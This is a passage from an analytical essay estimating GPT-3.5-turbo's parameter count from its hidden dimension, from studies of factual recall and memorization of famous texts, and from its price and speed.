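With *d* = 4,096, each layer has about 201 million parameters, and 32 layers have 6.4 billion. The model also has an input matrix that turns tokens into vectors and an output matrix. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each holds about 0.4 billion parameters. The total is therefore about 7.3 billion, or 6.9 billion if the model uses one matrix for both jobs, as some models do.

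If the hidden dimension is 4,608, the other likely value, a model with the same 32 layers has 8.6 or 9.1 billion parameters in total. The number of layers is the bigger assumption, because nobody has measured it. I assume 32 because other models of similar width have that many, including the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

### Models of known shape

The rule works well for some models and badly for others. In this table, the rule's results exclude the vocabulary matrices, and all parameter counts are in billions.

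| Model | Hidden dimension | Layers | Rule | Active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 12,288 | 96 | 174 | 175 | 175 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 6,144 | 44 | 19.9 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 46 | 11.7 | 27 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 | 13 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,096 | 94 | 18.9 | 22 | 235 |

The totals for the last three models match those in Li (2026), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which estimates model size from how many facts a model can recall.

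The first three models are dense and have standard layers, and the rule is accurate for them to within a few percent. GPT-NeoX-20B is a typical model of this kind with 20 billion parameters, and its hidden dimension is 6,144. For GPT-3.5-turbo to have the same shape, the logit analysis would have to have missed about a quarter of its dimensions, which is very unlikely.

Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, is also dense, but it has more than twice as many parameters as the rule predicts. Its feed-forward networks have three times as many parameters as the rule assumes. Its hidden dimension is 4,608, so at least one major developer has chosen that unusual number. Google released the model a few months after Finlayson's group made their measurement, so the group couldn't have taken it into account.

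The two MoE models share GPT-3.5-turbo's supposed hidden dimension of 4,096. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has twice as many active parameters as the rule predicts and seven times as many in total. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 94 layers and about 35 times the usual 7 billion parameters in total. It came out in 2025, so its design is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would have built in 2023, but it shows that a good model can be much deeper than is usual for its hidden dimension.

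The hidden dimension therefore constrains active parameters only loosely. Seven to nine billion is a reasonable guess for a dense model with standard layers, but models of about this width have had up to 27 billion. The hidden dimension puts almost no upper limit on total parameters, but it does rule out a dense model with 175 billion, which would need nearly 700 standard layers at a width of 4,608 or almost 870 at 4,096.

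### How 20 billion could fit

A dense model would need about 99 standard layers to reach 20 billion parameters at a hidden dimension of 4,096, or 78 at 4,608. GPT-3 has 96 layers, but it is three times as wide. That many layers would also have been an odd choice for a model OpenAI sold as fast and cheap, because each token must pass through them one after another.

Larger feed-forward networks are a more natural way to reach 20 billion parameters. With layers like those of Gemma 2 27B, a model with a hidden dimension of 4,608 would need about 34 layers. It would be dense and would fit the measurement without assuming that any outputs were faulty.

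An MoE design could make both popular figures, 7 billion and 20 billion, correct. The 32-layer model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 has 2.1 billion parameters in its attention matrices and 4.3 billion in its feed-forward networks. If each layer had four feed-forward networks as experts instead of one, the total would be 2.1 + 4 × 4.3 = 19.3 billion, or about 20 billion with the vocabulary matrices. If the model sent each token through only one expert per layer, about 7 billion parameters would be active per token. There's no evidence that OpenAI built this model.

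The two figures are a year apart, so they could also describe different models. OpenAI could have replaced a 20-billion-parameter model with a smaller one during that year.

### Estimates from obscure facts

Another approach is to test how much factual knowledge the model has stored. A model can't derive the founding date of a small town in Maine from general principles, so to answer correctly it must have stored the date in its parameters. Earlier research that Li cites estimated the capacity at about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that recalls more obscure facts should generally be larger.

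Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty and later dropped 89 that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the first tier to the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the last. Some name a little-known computer scientist and ask for their field and one piece of their work. Another language model grades the answers, and a model's score is its average over the seven tiers.

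To turn scores into sizes, Li tested 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points to the score. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For MoE models, the total parameter count predicted the score considerably better than the active count did, presumably because any expert can store facts.

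GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2%, ahead of the 55.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Li doesn't give a size for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the formula gives an estimate of 245 billion parameters in total, since (0.622 − 0.242) / 0.159 is 2.39 and 10 to that power is about 245. The 90% interval is from about 77 billion to 785 billion. Li gives almost the same estimate, 236 billion, for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 61.9%.

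This is far above both popular figures. The formula predicts a score of about 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 45% for one with 20 billion, close to the actual scores of Mistral 7B (37.6%) and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b (43.5%). No open model with fewer than 100 billion total parameters reached 58%. On the fifth tier, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 48% right, compared with 10% for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small and 15% for Gemma 3 27B.

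The point estimate is probably too high, though. The open models that scored closest to GPT-3.5 Turbo, at around 61%, included Command A, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3.5-122B and Mixtral 8x22B, which have between 111 billion and 141 billion parameters. The formula overestimates all four. It can also underestimate, as it does for one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 60.1% with 1.6 trillion parameters.

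If the true total were 20 billion, the formula's estimate would be 12 times too high, and if it were 7 billion, 35 times too high. The worst overestimate of an open model that Li mentions is sevenfold. OpenAI's training data could have been unusually rich in the kind of facts the questions cover, but it would have had to be richer in them than the data behind any of the open models, including many released years later.

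### The dispute over scoring

The first version of the study, from April 2026, subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on the hard tiers. The code raised these negative scores to zero, but the paper described them as unadjusted. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found this discrepancy and pointed out that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was either 1.5 trillion or 4.9 trillion parameters, depending on whether negative scores were raised to zero.

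Li accepted the criticism and removed the penalty, so wrong answers now score the same as refusals. This change fixed the inconsistency but favors models that guess. Estimates for individual models still shift by a factor of two or three depending on the penalty.

This matters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which guessed often. On the sixth tier it got 64% of the questions wrong and 13% right. But restoring the penalty wouldn't bring it down to the level of a small model. Subtracting its wrong answers in each tier, and counting negative tiers as zero, gives it a score of about 52%. The same calculation gives 51% for Command A, 50% for Llama 3 70B and 41% for Mistral Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo still looks like a model with around 70 to 110 billion parameters, well below 245 billion.

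### Estimates from famous texts

In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) also measured what models had memorized but got a very different result. He used 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, because they appear many times in the training data of nearly every large model. He gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 words and asked for the next word, which larger models predicted correctly more often.

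Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. When he left out each model in turn, the estimate of its size was always within a factor of two. The curve gives 17 billion parameters for GPT-3.5-turbo. He also compared models in pairs and reports a lower bound of 9 billion, the size of the largest dense model that GPT-3.5-turbo clearly beat.

If GPT-3.5-turbo is dense, this result supports 20 billion parameters well and counts slightly against 7 billion. The lower bound doesn't rule out 7 billion, because about one in ten of the pairwise comparisons of open models gave the wrong answer. The result also fits easily with the 8.6 to 9.1 billion parameters of a standard 32-layer model with a hidden dimension of 4,608.

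The curve usually underestimates the size of MoE models. Nikolić tried it on 16 of them. For 15, the estimate was between 20% and 67% of the true total, and for the other it was 1.7 times too high. If GPT-3.5-turbo is an MoE model and its estimate falls in the same 20% to 67% range, 17 billion would correspond to a true total between about 25 billion and 86 billion. Nikolić warns against converting the estimates in this way because the ratio varies so unpredictably.

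The two memory tests differ by a factor of 14 on GPT-3.5-turbo and by a similar factor on other OpenAI models. For GPT-4.1, Li estimates 2.2 trillion parameters and Nikolić 122 billion. The order reverses for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, where Li's factual questions imply about 28 billion and Nikolić's famous texts 99 billion. This reversal suggests that how each company trains its models affects the results.

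Refusals explain part of this, because Claude models often decline to answer when unsure, which lowers their factual scores. OpenAI's models may instead score too low on the famous texts. Fine-tuning for conversation can make a model worse at continuing a passage word for word, and a company worried about copyright might deliberately train its models not to recite books. Nikolić acknowledges that either would make his estimates too low. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo not to recite books.

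The factual test is harder to explain away if the model is small, because a model can fail to show what it has memorized in more ways than it can answer questions about facts it never stored. This makes a total well above 20 billion parameters more likely than the popular figures suggest. An MoE model would also fit the narrow hidden dimension. The ranges from the two tests overlap only at around 80 billion, and only if GPT-3.5-turbo is an MoE model, but both ranges are too rough to treat that number as an estimate.

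### Price and speed

GPT-3.5-turbo's launch price was a tenth of text-davinci-003's. If price were proportional to size and text-davinci-003 had GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, GPT-3.5-turbo would have 17.5 billion. This is close to 20 billion, but both assumptions are doubtful because OpenAI never disclosed the size of text-davinci-003 and price cuts can have other causes.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, does this more carefully for GPT-4o. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than 55 tokens per second and cost $30 for the same output. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and that an Nvidia H200 processor cost $3 an hour, then calculated how fast and how cheaply a company could run smaller versions of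 GPT-4. A version about an eighth of the size matched GPT-4o best, which gave roughly 200 billion parameters. He said this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

A rough calculation shows that the uncertainty would be greater for GPT-3.5-turbo. Suppose OpenAI used A100 processors at $2 an hour and got 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At two operations per active parameter, processing a million tokens would cost about 6 cents for a model with 7 billion active parameters, 18 cents for 20 billion and $1.56 for 175 billion. Real costs would be higher, because processors are sometimes idle and work less efficiently when generating text than when reading a prompt. At the launch price of $2 per million tokens, OpenAI would probably have lost money on a dense 175-billion-parameter model but could have made a healthy profit on either smaller model.

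Price is also weak evidence of an MoE model's total size. The processors need enough memory for all the experts, but many customers can share that cost. Speed is weak evidence too, because a company can make a large model respond faster by splitting it across more processors.

Erdil gives a reason to expect that OpenAI would have wanted a smaller model. Once ChatGPT became popular, the cost of running a model began to matter more relative to the cost of training it, so it made sense to train smaller models on more text. He dates the shift to smaller models to 2023, the year GPT-3.5-turbo came out. But his argument is mostly about the cost per token, so it supports a low active parameter count but doesn't settle the total parameter count.
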